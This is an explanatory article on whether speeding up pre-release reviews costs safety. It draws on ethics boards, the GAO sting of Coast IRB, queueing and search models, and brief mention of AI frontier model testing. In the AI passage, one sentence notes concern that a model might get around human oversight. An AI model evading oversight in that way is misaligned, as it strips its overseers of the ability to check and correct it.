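# Does faster review before release cost safety, or only save delay? Evidence from ethics boards, environmental assessment and AI testing

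## What does a review before release do, and where does its time go?

A review gate is a check that someone must complete before an activity or product may go ahead. Hospitals need one before they enrol patients in a trial, US federal agencies before they license a pipeline, and AI companies, increasingly, before they release a new model. Applicants have long complained that these reviews are slow, and governments and institutions regularly try to speed them up. Whether doing so reduces safety depends on which part of the review time they cut.

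Ethics boards judge research on human beings. US law calls them institutional review boards (IRBs), and most other countries call them research ethics committees. Congress made them compulsory for federally funded research in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A US board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The members read the protocol (the study's written plan) and the consent form, and judge whether the risks are reasonable given what the study might achieve. They can approve the study, demand changes or reject it. Studies with little risk get an expedited review, in which one or two members decide without a meeting, and some kinds are exempt.

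An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely environmental effects that authorities must have before they approve the project. In the US, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to assess environmental effects before they act and to publish their findings, but it does not require them to choose the least damaging option. Many routine actions need no individual assessment because they fall under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that agencies presume harmless. Other actions may require fieldwork that can only be done in certain seasons, such as counting fish that are present only in spring.

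The newest kind of pre-release review is for frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Staff, and sometimes outside testers or government institutes, test a model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people seeking to release a model and the people judging it therefore work for the same company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses Californian and European rules, also covers some models that only the company's own staff use, because of the concern that a model might get around human oversight.

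### Two errors, one of them easy to see

Reviewers can let through a serious problem they could have found, which is a missed harm. They can also hold up something harmless by refusing it, demanding unnecessary changes, or keeping it waiting. Unnecessary demands can have ordinary causes. In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, a study by and for the directors of IRBs in the University of California, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) mention that committee members may at times compete to spot errors in a study's design.

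Delay is visible from the day of submission, and the person waiting knows when it began and can usually estimate its cost. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports the number of days for every type of review in each quarter and includes a survey on whether researchers found the wait acceptable. Neither measures how many flaws the boards missed. News coverage also emphasizes delay. When OpenAI tightened its safety controls in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* already listed longer release cycles among the consequences.

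Harm that reviewers miss is rare, because most files contain no serious flaw and reviewers catch many of the flaws that do exist. It can also be slow to appear. A drug's side effect may take years to show, and a dam may take a decade to wipe out a river's salmon. Even then the cause is often in doubt, since people in drug trials are frequently already ill and salmon decline for other reasons too. Harm that reviewers prevent leaves almost nothing to count, because a trial they corrected goes ahead safely and looks just like one that needed no correction.

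### Queue, applicant, examination

Elapsed time is the calendar time from submission to decision, and it has three parts. In queue time, the file waits for a reviewer, a meeting or a signature. The applicant takes some of the time to answer questions or rewrite. The rest is examination time, when someone is looking for problems.

Few institutions record all three. *Research ethics review at University Eduardo Mondlane (UEM)/Maputo Central Hospital, Mozambique (2013–2016)* (Sacarlal, Muchanga and colleagues, 2018) gives one of the better breakdowns, covering a committee's first four years. On average, a protocol took 16 days to reach its first meeting, and the committee took another 7 to send its comments. The investigator then took 36 days to reply, and final approval followed 3 days later. These steps add up to 62 days, but the reported average for the whole process is 56, probably because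 the averages cover different sets of protocols. More than half of the time was therefore spent waiting for the investigator's reply. More than 90% of protocols needed extra information or correction.

At Boston University, by contrast, the board's office accounted for most of the time. Nine studies that went to the full board got their decisions in the third quarter of 2026, after a median of 22 days. Investigators had them for a median of one day, and the board's office had them for the other 21. The figures don't show how much of that time was spent reading and how much was spent waiting.

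There is reason to suspect that files spend much of a review waiting to be examined. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (Christian, Goldberg and colleagues, 2002) cites a national evaluation of US boards in the 1990s, in which discussion of a new protocol took an average of 21 minutes at boards with few files and 3 minutes at boards with many. Members also read the protocols beforehand, so the full examination took longer than the discussion, but the reviews lasted weeks.

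The arithmetic that follows uses an invented review of 60 days. The file waits in a queue for 40 days, the applicant has it for 12, and reviewers examine it for 8.

### What a day of examination buys

Search theory, a branch of applied mathematics, provides a simple model of looking for something that may be hard to find. *Comparison of Innovative Strategies for the Coverage Problem* (Ibrahim, Rego and Busvelle, 2025) applies it to underwater gliders searching for a radioactive source. The paper doesn't discuss committees, so it is only an analogy for review.

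Let P(t) be the chance that the searcher has still not found the target at time t. In a short interval Δt the searcher finds it with probability kΔt, where k is the detection rate. The chance of still having missed it is then

P(t + Δt) = P(t) × (1 − kΔt).

If k is constant, then as the interval shrinks towards zero, the chance of not having found the flaw after t days becomes P(t) = exp(−kt), so the chance of having found it is 1 − exp(−kt).

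If k is 0.3 a day, a value chosen only for illustration, eight days of examination find a serious flaw with a probability of about 91%, and four days find it with a probability of 70%. Halving the examination therefore shortens a 60-day review by 4 days and lowers the probability of detection by 21 percentage points. Removing the whole 40-day queue does not lower it, because t includes only the days on which somebody is looking. Each extra day of examination also adds less to that probability than the one before. The first adds 26 points and the eighth about 3, so a cut does the most harm when the examination is already very short.

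This curve holds only if the search is what Ibrahim and colleagues call memoryless, meaning that each day's chance of success is independent of the days before. In practice, a reviewer's chance of success depends on the earlier days. Reviewers get tired and go back over the same pages, but they also build up an understanding of a file that makes the fifth day more productive than the first.

Another problem with the constant k is that detection depends on more than time. The gliders' detection rate falls to nearly zero when the target is outside the sensor's range, however long they search. Expertise limits reviewers in the same way, so a board without a statistician could spend a month on a study and still miss a statistical flaw. In 1998 the US Inspector General concluded that boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise" (quoted by Christian and colleagues). More days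 would fix only the second of those three problems.

Some flaws are also harder to find than others. Suppose half are easy (k = 1) and half are hard (k = 0.05). An eight-day review then finds 66% of all flaws and a four-day review finds 58%, a loss of 8 points instead of 21. Nearly all of the extra flaws missed by the shorter review are hard ones, which may well be the ones that matter.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how likely they are to find a problem. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) distinguishes the true chance that a search succeeds from the chance searchers calculate from their beliefs about where the target is. A board that expects problems in consent forms will spend its time on them, and may believe it has a 91% chance of finding a problem while missing a dosing error in an appendix.

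### Why queues explode

Queue time depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are, and the relation is far from a straight line. In the simplest queueing model, the average file waits

u / (1 − u) review-lengths,

where u is utilisation, the share of the time that the reviewer is occupied, and a review-length is the average time one review takes. At 50% utilisation the wait is one review-length. At 80% it is 4, at 90% it is 9, and at 95% it is 19. A reviewer with slack works off a bad week in the next quiet one, whereas a reviewer at 95% has one spare hour in twenty to do it with, and the next bad week arrives first. The same steepness works in the other direction: taking about one file in six off the desk of a reviewer at 95% brings utilisation down to 80% and cuts the average wait by almost four-fifths.

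The formula is exact for a single reviewer who takes files in order of arrival, when files arrive at random and review lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution). It gives a long-run average, so it does not apply to a backlog that is still growing. At 100% utilisation there is no such average, because the queue never stops growing. Waits are shorter when the work is more regular. If arrivals and review lengths both varied half as much, the wait at 95% utilisation would be about 5 review-lengths, according to a standard refinement of the formula.

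Real boards behave at least roughly this way. Caligiuri and colleagues studied 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses and found that approval took longer where each staff member had more protocols to handle. BYU's *IRB Metrics* warns that submissions peak in March, April and September, when reviews may take longer.

Some waiting comes from the meeting schedule rather than the workload. The committee in Maputo meets on the first Thursday of each month, so a file that arrives on a random day would wait about 15 days even if the members had nothing else to do. The average wait there was 16 days. Meeting twice a month would have cut this by perhaps a week, provided that members did not need the time between meetings for reading.

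Queue time depends partly on examination time, so a manager may be tempted to shorten the queue by cutting the examination. In the invented review, the 40-day wait is five times as long as the 8-day examination, which corresponds to a utilisation of 83%. If the reviewer spends only 4 days on each file, utilisation falls to 42% and the queue almost disappears. Adding a second reviewer would shorten the queue about as much while keeping the examination at 8 days.

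| Change to the invented review | Queue | With applicant | Examination | Total days | Chance of finding a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 12 | 8 | 60 | 91% |
| Halve the examination | 3 | 12 | 4 | 19 | 70% |
| Add a second reviewer | 2 | 12 | 8 | 22 | 91% |

An overloaded office that cuts examination by 4 days will therefore report a much larger gain in speed, 41 days in this example. Hiring more staff would have saved nearly as much time. The table somewhat overstates the gain from both remedies, because it keeps the applicant's time at 12 days and assumes that revised files skip the queue when they return, which they often do not.

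The applicant's share of the time can also shrink. At the Medical College of Wisconsin, the investigator and a colleague come to the board's meeting and answer questions on the spot. Turnaround fell by 71%, to 20 days, according to Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%*. That figure measures only speed, but in principle the board can still examine the study just as thoroughly, and it may learn more from a live answer than from a letter.

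### When is faster worth it?

Some accelerations do cost detection, and a few of those will be worth the price. The break-even rule is that a faster review pays when

benefit of the days saved > (chance of a serious flaw) × (loss of detection) × (size of the harm).

If the change causes no loss of detection, as when a queue disappears and the examination stays as it was, any benefit that exceeds the expense and effort of making it is enough to justify it. Otherwise, the time saved has to be weighed against the extra flaws missed. Suppose that one file in fifty has a serious flaw. Halving the examination in the invented review then lets through an extra 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.0042 flaws per file, or about one for every 240 files. Together, those 240 projects start about 9,700 days sooner. One serious harm is probably not worse than that much delay if the harm is a leaky database in a questionnaire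 study. The answer is much less obvious for a drug trial that could kill several volunteers, particularly if the drug would also save lives once on sale.

That comparison overstates the benefit of halving the examination, because the alternative is rarely to do nothing. Compared with adding a second reviewer, halving the examination saves only about 3 days per file, or about 700 days (plus a salary) for each extra flaw missed. The right-hand side of the comparison is unchanged.

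On the same numbers, a mistake would be hard to notice. A board that reviews 100 files a year would miss a serious flaw every five or six years with the long examination and every 20 months with the short one, and some of those flaws would never come to light. Researchers, however, would notice the 41 days within the first couple of months.

The rule assumes that harm and delay can be measured in the same unit and weighed by their averages, which is defensible for many small risks but much less so for a single irreversible one. It also assumes that any flaw found in review gets fixed and would not otherwise have been caught later, for instance through monitoring after approval. It leaves out false alarms, which a longer examination may well multiply. And it treats the chance of a serious flaw as fixed, although applicants may take less care over what they submit if they know that nobody reads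 it closely.

### Why slow approvals can look dangerous

Comparing how often harm follows quick and slow approvals can make faster review look safer even when it detects fewer problems, because hard cases take longer to review and are also more likely to cause harm.

Suppose a board gets 1,000 simple files, of which 1% have a serious flaw, and 1,000 difficult ones, of which 10% do. It examines the simple files for 4 days and the difficult ones for 8. On the detection curve above, it misses 3 flaws among the simple files and 9 among the difficult ones. If it had given the difficult files only 4 days, it would have missed 30. The longer review therefore reduced the number of missed flaws, but someone comparing only the outcomes for the two groups would conclude that it tripled them.

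The records of real boards show this sorting. In Maputo, protocols that the hospital's committee could approve by itself took 56 days on average. Those that also had to go to the national committee, typically because they were clinical trials, collected biological samples or involved vulnerable people, took 161. In California, trials that needed a biosafety review were among the slowest. A comparison that ignored this sorting would confuse the effect of review time with the effect of riskier research on more vulnerable people.

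An overloaded board has a long queue and hurried members, so its approvals may be both slow and careless. The total time a review takes is therefore a poor guide to how long the board spent examining the application.

Better evidence comes from cases where something unrelated to a file's risk determines how long its review takes. This can be a legal deadline, as in drug review, or a reviewer's unusually full month. In a seeded test, researchers go further and submit the same file, with a known serious flaw, to many reviewers to see who finds it. Assigning files to committees at random would also work, since review times can differ widely between committees. At the California campuses, 3 of the 15 committees had a median committee review of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the rest. But Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to define or measure review quality, so those three committees may have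 been the most careful or the worst organised.

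## Do slower ethics boards protect research participants better?

For decades, a US study that recruited patients at forty hospitals needed approval from about forty ethics boards. Researchers resented the repetition, and federal rules now send most federally funded studies of this kind to a single board. But the old system gave several research teams a natural experiment. Because every board received the same protocol, the study's riskiness could not explain why one board took ten times as long as another.

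### How a board reviews a protocol

The researcher sends the board the protocol, the consent form, a curriculum vitae and often a copy of a medical licence. The board's staff check that the package is complete and decide which review route it should take.

A study can be exempt if its participants face almost no risk, as in many anonymous surveys. Researchers usually can't declare their own study exempt, so someone in the board's office has to agree. A study can get expedited review if it fits a federal list of categories and carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine medical examination. "Expedited" refers to who decides, not how quickly. The chair, or an experienced member the chair picks, reads the file and can approve it or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it.

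Everything else goes to a meeting of the full board. At many boards one member, the primary reviewer, studies the file closely and presents it to the others, who may have read much less of it. The members then discuss the study and vote. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, lists the requirements for approval. The risks must be reasonable for what the study might achieve and as small as the researcher can make them. Participants must give informed consent, and the researcher must protect their privacy. Boards often attach conditions to their approval, and the file then goes back to the researcher for changes before anyone can enrol. The board reviews riskier studies again at least once a year.

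Ethics boards vary a great deal in how carefully they read what they review. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO finding that some boards spent one or two minutes on each review, often mostly on the consent form.

### One protocol, many boards

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports how a single study was reviewed at 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study tested no treatment, and the team had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites expedited it, 31 sent it to a full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286.

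Most of the changes the boards asked for in that time were to wording. Boards at 76% of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% required any change to the study's procedures or substance. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the applications, or more than 100 hours per site. Twelve sites asked for provisions that, in the researchers' judgment, increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The detection curve doesn't account for reviewers adding flaws as well as finding them. The researchers had been through the delays themselves and were hardly neutral about which changes had substance, but their opinion doesn't affect the count of days.

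Stair and colleagues (2001), in *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol*, followed an asthma drug trial through 44 boards. The boards took a median of 38 days, and the middle half took between 26 and 62. Local investigators took a median of 58 days just to submit their applications, longer than the boards took to review them. Eight boards approved the trial with few or no changes, and the average was 3.5 changes per site. The boards required 91% of sites to change the consent form, but they also looked beyond its wording, requiring 45% to change the study's logistics or supervision and 43% to change the research process.

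All 44 boards eventually approved the basic protocol, including who could take part and what treatment they would get. Either the protocol was sound, in which case the last 43 boards added little beyond local adjustments, or it had a flaw that all 44 missed. Nobody had planted a flaw to test the boards, so the result can't show which.

Even the boards' attention to consent forms did not always produce good ones. In *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, Silverman and colleagues (2001) examined the forms that 16 boards had approved for the same trial, which compared two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. Only 3 of the 16 forms had every federally required basic element. Six lacked one, four lacked two, and three lacked three or more. On average, the forms required a reading level near the end of high school, and the hardest required some college education.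 The boards also disagreed on matters of principle. Five allowed consent by telephone, three let prisoners enrol, and one waived consent altogether.

Of these studies, the one by Silverman and colleagues comes closest to measuring detection, because the regulations define what a complete form is. Thirteen of the 16 boards missed a required element that a reader with a checklist could have found in a few minutes. However, a missing element does not mean that anyone was injured, and Silverman and colleagues did not relate the gaps to how long each board took.

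Oddly, expedited reviews took longer than full-board reviews when 68 hospitals joined a study of intensive care nurses' working conditions. The medians were 30 and 25 days, according to *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, a trade report on how the hospitals reviewed the study. Approval took from 1 to 303 days, and application forms ran from 1 to 31 pages. Elaine Larson of Columbia University, who helped run the study, thought it qualified for expedited review. Most hospitals agreed, but 14 called it exempt and 12 sent it to the full board.

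Marjorie Speers, then head of an organisation that accredits ethics boards, offered two explanations in the same report. A hospital may have only a couple of people who do expedited reviews, each with a big workload, or a member deciding alone may be less confident than the same member in a meeting. The first explanation is the queue described in the previous section, since a short examination doesn't help a file that waits three weeks for the one person allowed to read it. The comparison is limited because each hospital chose its own route, and those that chose the full board may simply have had boards that met often.

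The length of a board's review is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a study is. The slowest Veterans Affairs site took 15 times as long as the fastest to review the same application, and most of the correspondence concerned wording. The four studies don't show that the long reviews were useless, because none of them counted injuries to participants or used a protocol with a known serious flaw. Two of them involved almost no physical risk, so even a perfect board would have found little to prevent. A board that took 300 days to review a nurses' questionnaire might still do excellent work on a cancer trial.

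### Why nobody knows how many injuries boards prevent

Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, collected 43 studies of US boards, none of which evaluated whether boards were effective at protecting participants. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), GAO was still calling on the government to examine the boards' effectiveness and improve its oversight of them. The Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO), a group of US researchers and board professionals, has been working on how effectiveness might be measured, but there is still no accepted measure.

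Injuries to participants are too rare to be a practical measure of how well a board protects them. In the invented review from the previous section, one file in fifty has a serious flaw, an eight-day examination misses 9% of the flaws and a four-day examination misses 30%. The longer examination therefore lets through 1.8 flawed studies per thousand, and the shorter one lets through 6. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, would require about 3,500 studies at each speed. A board that handles 100 files a year would need 35 years to review enough studies at just one speed. Even this estimate assumes that every missed flaw causes an injury, and that someone notices the injury and traces it back to the review.

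A seeded test needs far fewer cases because every file in it has a planted flaw. Researchers would need about 55 boards at each speed to distinguish detection rates of 91% and 70% with the same reliability. The GAO ran a seeded test on three boards, but nobody appears to have run one on the scale needed.

### The gel that did not exist

In 2008 GAO investigators, none of whom had medical expertise, invented a device company, a researcher called Jonathan Kruger and a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc, which would supposedly help women heal after abdominal surgery. The protocol had someone pour a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen at the end of the operation, after the surgeon had left the room. The active ingredient made up 2.5% of the gel, and the protocol did not identify the rest. It mentioned animal studies but gave no results. The gel also matched several examples of "significant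 risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices and inspects the boards that review trials of them.

The investigators sent the protocol to three commercial boards. A manager at one, Fox, judged it so poor that she did not pass it to the board. She worried that the gel could cause infection, or even sepsis, and asked for the animal results. Members of another board, Argus, voted unanimously against it. They wanted to know where the operations would take place and who made the gel, and one member with 15 years' experience called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators could not answer the questions and withdrew.

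The members of Coast IRB, in Colorado, approved the gel protocol by seven votes to none. The record of the later hearing, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2009), describes their review. The primary reviewer thought the gel was "probably very safe". A doctor on the board asked whether the FDA had cleared the gel for sale, as the company claimed, but told colleagues by e-mail that the answer would not change his recommendation. Nobody contacted the FDA. The chair relied on the doctor's recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol. Coast's only substantial request was to simplify the consent form so that someone with a fifth-grade education could understand it.

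This happened because too few members examined the file, not because the board lacked expertise. Five of the seven members had medical training, and the primary reviewer was an obstetrician-gynaecologist who also chaired a hospital's ethics board. If each of seven members reads a file independently and has a 30% chance of spotting a particular flaw, the board has a 92% chance of finding it. If one member reads it and the other six defer, the minutes will still record seven votes, but the chance of finding the flaw is only 30%.

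#### How long did it take?

Coast gave the protocol conditional approval on October 30, 2008, and final approval on November 6. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, had told the committee's staff that members normally voted within 24 to 48 hours of receiving a protocol, but at the hearing he could not say how long this one had taken. The GAO published no times for Fox or Argus, so the test is not evidence that the careful boards were slower. Fox may well have been quicker than Coast, since its manager rejected the protocol before any meeting.

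The time Coast needed to uncover the fraud, once it had a reason to look, is a better guide to what its review left out. After the committee wrote to Coast in February 2009, Dueber and his staff spent three or four hours checking the company behind the gel, its telephone numbers and the licences, and found that they were fake. The copy of Kruger's medical licence was dated 1990, although Virginia doctors must renew theirs every two years. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the agency had never cleared the gel.

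So a few hours of checking would have been enough, and Coast had a week between the two approvals to do it. It could have doubled or tripled its examination without adding a day to the elapsed time. Asked at the hearing, Kutz said that Coast's emphasis on speed had probably contributed to the failure. That is plausible, but another month in a queue would not have led anyone to check the FDA's database.

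Fox and Argus did not make those checks either. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes Kutz as saying that no one had caught "the fact that it was a bogus study". Two of the three boards saw that the gel was dangerous, but none noticed that the licence was forged.

#### Coast's defence

Dueber told the subcommittee that the GAO had defrauded his company and that the board had done everything FDA regulations required. He said the regulations did not oblige a board to verify a doctor's credentials. He also produced a toxicologist's report, completed the day before the hearing, which found no scientific basis for calling the gel's ingredients unsafe at the proposed dose. Bart Stupak, who chaired the subcommittee, asked how an expert could have tested the 97.5% of the gel that the protocol never identified, and Dueber did not have an answer.

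Joanne Less of the FDA made the better point that a real company with a significant-risk device would also have needed the FDA's permission before starting the trial, so the ethics board was not the only barrier. But that barrier works only if the company applies for permission, and a company that lies to its ethics board about having FDA clearance is very unlikely to do so.

In April 2009 the FDA sent Coast a warning letter. The company agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new participants into ongoing ones (FDA, *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*, 2009). Dueber promised that within 30 days the company would have new people, new procedures and even a new name (quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, *IRB Found Coasting Through*). By the end of April it had announced that it would close (Koustas, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors*,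 2009).

### What three boards can prove

The test proves that a working board, which researchers had named as their reviewer in more than 70 agreements covering federally funded research, could approve a dangerous study without noticing the danger. It provides almost no evidence of how common such boards were. Even if the three boards tested had been chosen at random, one failure among them would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between 1% and 91%.

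The GAO picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork rather than choosing at random, and Kutz said that Coast attracted attention by sending a coupon for a free review. The failure rate was therefore probably higher than it would have been across all boards. The three boards may also have faced different tests. Kutz's testimony suggests that only Coast received the false claim of FDA clearance, which it then took as a reason to skip a risk assessment. Without that claim, Coast might have been less willing to approve the protocol.

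Felix Khin-Maung-Gyi, who ran a commercial board that was taking over some of Coast's studies, told Relias Media that there was "one bad apple" and that the system was working. Speers, however, thought that some hospital boards could have made the same mistake. In the hundreds of accreditation applications she had seen, many boards were unsure what a plan for monitoring participants' safety should contain, so they could easily overlook that this protocol had none. Both had an interest in the matter, he as the head of a commercial board and she because her organisation accredits boards and none of the three had its accreditation. But her view draws on many more boards than the GAO tested, and it fits the gaps that Silverman and colleagues found in hospital consent forms.

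The FDA's ordinary inspections had not revealed how Coast reviewed protocols. Less testified that inspectors usually spend a few days at a board and follow two or three studies through its records. They had visited Coast four times, and the first three visits found minor deviations. The fourth, in 2007, followed a complaint and led to a warning letter, because Coast's chief executive at the time had assigned an expedited review to someone with only a high school education. The FDA suspended Coast's use of expedited review and restored it after the company submitted a plan to correct the problem. Seven months after the warning letter, the full board approved Adhesiabloc. Such inspections can establish that a board followed its procedures, but testing whether its members notice danger requires giving them a dangerous protocol to review.

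A board's approval rate doesn't show how well it protects participants. Edward Markey, a member of the committee, counted 356 protocols in Coast's records, all approved, with one dissenting vote out of 2,492. Dueber disputed the figures and said that Coast had turned down some studies, though he did not know how many. All 44 boards in the asthma trial also approved its protocol, and nobody accused them of negligence, though they had asked for changes first.

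### When applicants can choose the fastest board

The GAO also tested the companies that hire ethics boards by setting up a fake board whose office was a mailbox. It registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services, listed a three-legged dog as its president, and advertised "Fast Approval!". Five companies made enquiries. A sixth sent in materials for a real trial involving invasive surgery, because it wanted to add a clinic to the trial. Stupak said the company's research coordinator had chosen the board for its low price and quick turnaround. The GAO turned the work down, but it could have approved the new clinic without breaking any registration rule, because the research was privately funded and involved no product that the FDA regulates.

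Applicants who can choose their board can try another if the first rejects their study. Suppose that each board catches a serious flaw 91% of the time and that a rejected applicant tries up to three boards in all. The chance that the flawed study gets through rises from 9% with one board to 25% with three. At a detection rate of 70%, it rises from 30% to 66%. These figures assume that the boards judge independently, that the applicant ignores every warning and that no board learns of an earlier refusal. The last assumption was realistic in 2009. The FDA had considered making researchers disclose earlier refusals, but it dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping for a board was not a significant problem. Less added that companies sometimes approach several boards at once for legitimate reasons. Coast had used the FDA's decision in its advertising. The coupon invited researchers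 to compare Coast with other boards and promised to destroy their documents if they went elsewhere.

Commercial pressure is a more convincing reason to worry about fast boards than speed itself. A board that earns its fees by being quick has an incentive to review studies less carefully, because customers can see how long a review takes but not how thorough it is. A board can also compete honestly by hiring more reviewers and meeting every day, but outsiders will find it hard to tell which kind of board they are looking at. This concern has grown since 2009 because commercial boards review an increasing share of US drug research. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a brief from a philanthropy that campaigns for reform, argues that private equity investment in such boards can create conflicts of interest that affect their reviews.

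### Two approved trials that went wrong

No patient received Adhesiabloc, but in 2002 a 47-year-old man died at a Texas research centre in an antipsychotic drug trial that an ethics board had approved. Kutz describes how the man spent 22 days in the researchers' care with fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure before his heart stopped. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that the researchers told participants about them. The lead researcher also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man who was not licensed to practise medicine in the United States.

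The board could have caught the first failure before the trial began. Without any rare expertise, a member who compared the warning label with the consent form would have seen what was missing, probably within an hour. More review time would not have helped with the unlicensed doctor, because the lead researcher delegated the work to him during the trial. The FDA's investigation after the death found that the board had repeatedly broken the rules and not supervised the trial adequately. Another month of deliberation before approval probably would not have saved the man, but a visit in the first week of his illness might have.

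Lack of expertise was the bigger problem in a London trial in March 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells and had never been given to humans. Within hours all six were seriously ill, and they went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived. Both the British drug regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. A group of scientists led by Gordon Duff investigated for the government and concluded that the animal studies had met the regulatory requirements but had failed to predict a safe dose.

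A general committee could have reread those animal studies for weeks and found them reassuring. Duff's group wanted regulators to consult independent specialists about unusual drugs like this one, and companies to base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect in people. It also recommended giving such drugs to one volunteer first and then waiting. In London the men received their infusions about ten minutes apart, so all six had the drug in their blood before anyone understood what it was doing to the first. Waiting a day between volunteers would have lengthened the trial by about a week and probably spared five of the men.

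## Does one standard review lose protection that many local reviews gave?

A trial at forty hospitals used to go before forty boards, any of which might notice a problem the others had missed. Under the single IRB model, one board reviews the study for every participating hospital. This removes much repeated work, but a mistake by that board affects every site.

### How one board replaced many

In 2006 the FDA recommended a single board for multi-site trials but left the choice to companies and hospitals. Funders later made single review mandatory. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it expected single review for the multi-site studies it pays for, starting in 2018. Since January 2020 the Common Rule, a regulation shared by the federal agencies that fund research on people, has required single review for most of that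 research when it involves more than one US institution, according to GAO. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* lists exceptions for when a law (including tribal law) requires more than one review and for when the funding agency decides that a single board is unsuitable.

Trials that drug companies pay for themselves mostly fall outside those rules. The FDA regulation that covers them, reposted in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research* (as of February 2026), says institutions "may" rely on another board but does not require it. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making single review compulsory. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (June 2026), a government plan to speed up drug trials, still described the FDA as "considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that formal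 rulemaking can take more than a year.

The signals since then are mixed. In August the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, put the rule under "Final Actions and Guidance Documents" in *The Foundation's Role in Advancing Medical Product Development in the United States* (2026). Its *Detailed Crosswalk* (2026) lists the rule as an item on the government's 2026 regulatory agenda. Both listings would fit a rule that the FDA is close to finishing, but neither document gives an effective date.

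Before one board can act for several hospitals, each hospital has to sign a reliance agreement, which sets out who is responsible for what. The reviewing board examines the protocol, and each relying hospital tells the board about its "local context", such as state laws on consent or a researcher's financial interests, so that the board can adapt that site's consent form. The hospital still checks its own staff's training and runs its other committees, such as the one for radiation safety. It also remains responsible for safeguarding participants under the Common Rule (eCFR, *Cooperative Research*). SMART IRB, a national scheme, offers a standard agreement so that hospitals don't have to negotiate a new one for every study.

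### Where the time went

Central boards seem to be quicker. Goyal and colleagues studied nine large heart trials that ran between 2004 and 2017, and found that sites with a central board got regulatory approval faster than sites with a local one. Sites still took almost nine months overall to start up, and the fastest tenth took less than four, according to a trade report on the study, *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start-Up Times* (2021). Deepak Bhatt, a Harvard cardiologist who wrote a commentary on the study, blamed the delay on contracts as well as ethics review, and using a single board does not speed up contracts.

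The results were less encouraging in a study of 85 sites. Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study*, compared the routes by which sites joined a study that had one central board. Of the 72 submissions, 40% used local review, 46% used the SMART IRB agreement, 10% used a separate agreement between the two institutions, and 4% needed only a letter of support. The SMART IRB sites, which agreed to let another board review the study, had the longest median times for both the local step and the central board's approval.

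The agreement may not have caused the delay, because nobody assigned sites to routes at random. Central approval took 103 days longer at sites affiliated with major research universities than at others. The local step took 129 days less in the Midwest than in the South, and 91 days more at sites where the paperwork began in February 2019 or later. If large universities tended to choose SMART IRB, their slow offices would make it look slow. Still, HHS reports that NIH plans to expand SMART IRB, and these figures give little reason to expect that a standard contract will be signed quickly.

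Interviews help explain the delays. For *Stakeholder Experiences with the Single IRB Review Process*, Corneli, Dombeck and colleagues (2021) interviewed 34 board representatives, company staff, investigators and trial coordinators. One coordinator's hospital aimed to open trials within 90 days and could do it in a week or two when a central board had reviewed them. But a board representative described doing a "shadow review", reading the whole protocol to tell the outside board which local requirements applied. An investigator complained that their university took too long to sign off on decisions it had already handed over.

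A second set of interviews, about the NIH policy, found that much of the work had moved to the reviewing boards. An official quoted in *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli, McKenna and colleagues, 2023) said their institution had less to review and could give more attention to its own high-risk studies. One reviewing board had a minimal-risk study with 50 sites, each wanting its own approval letter and consent template, so a single amendment could mean changing 50 forms. Another institution moved three full-time staff from other duties. By the queueing formula in the first section, a board at 80% utilisation that takes on one-eighth more work goes to 90%, and its average wait more than doubles.

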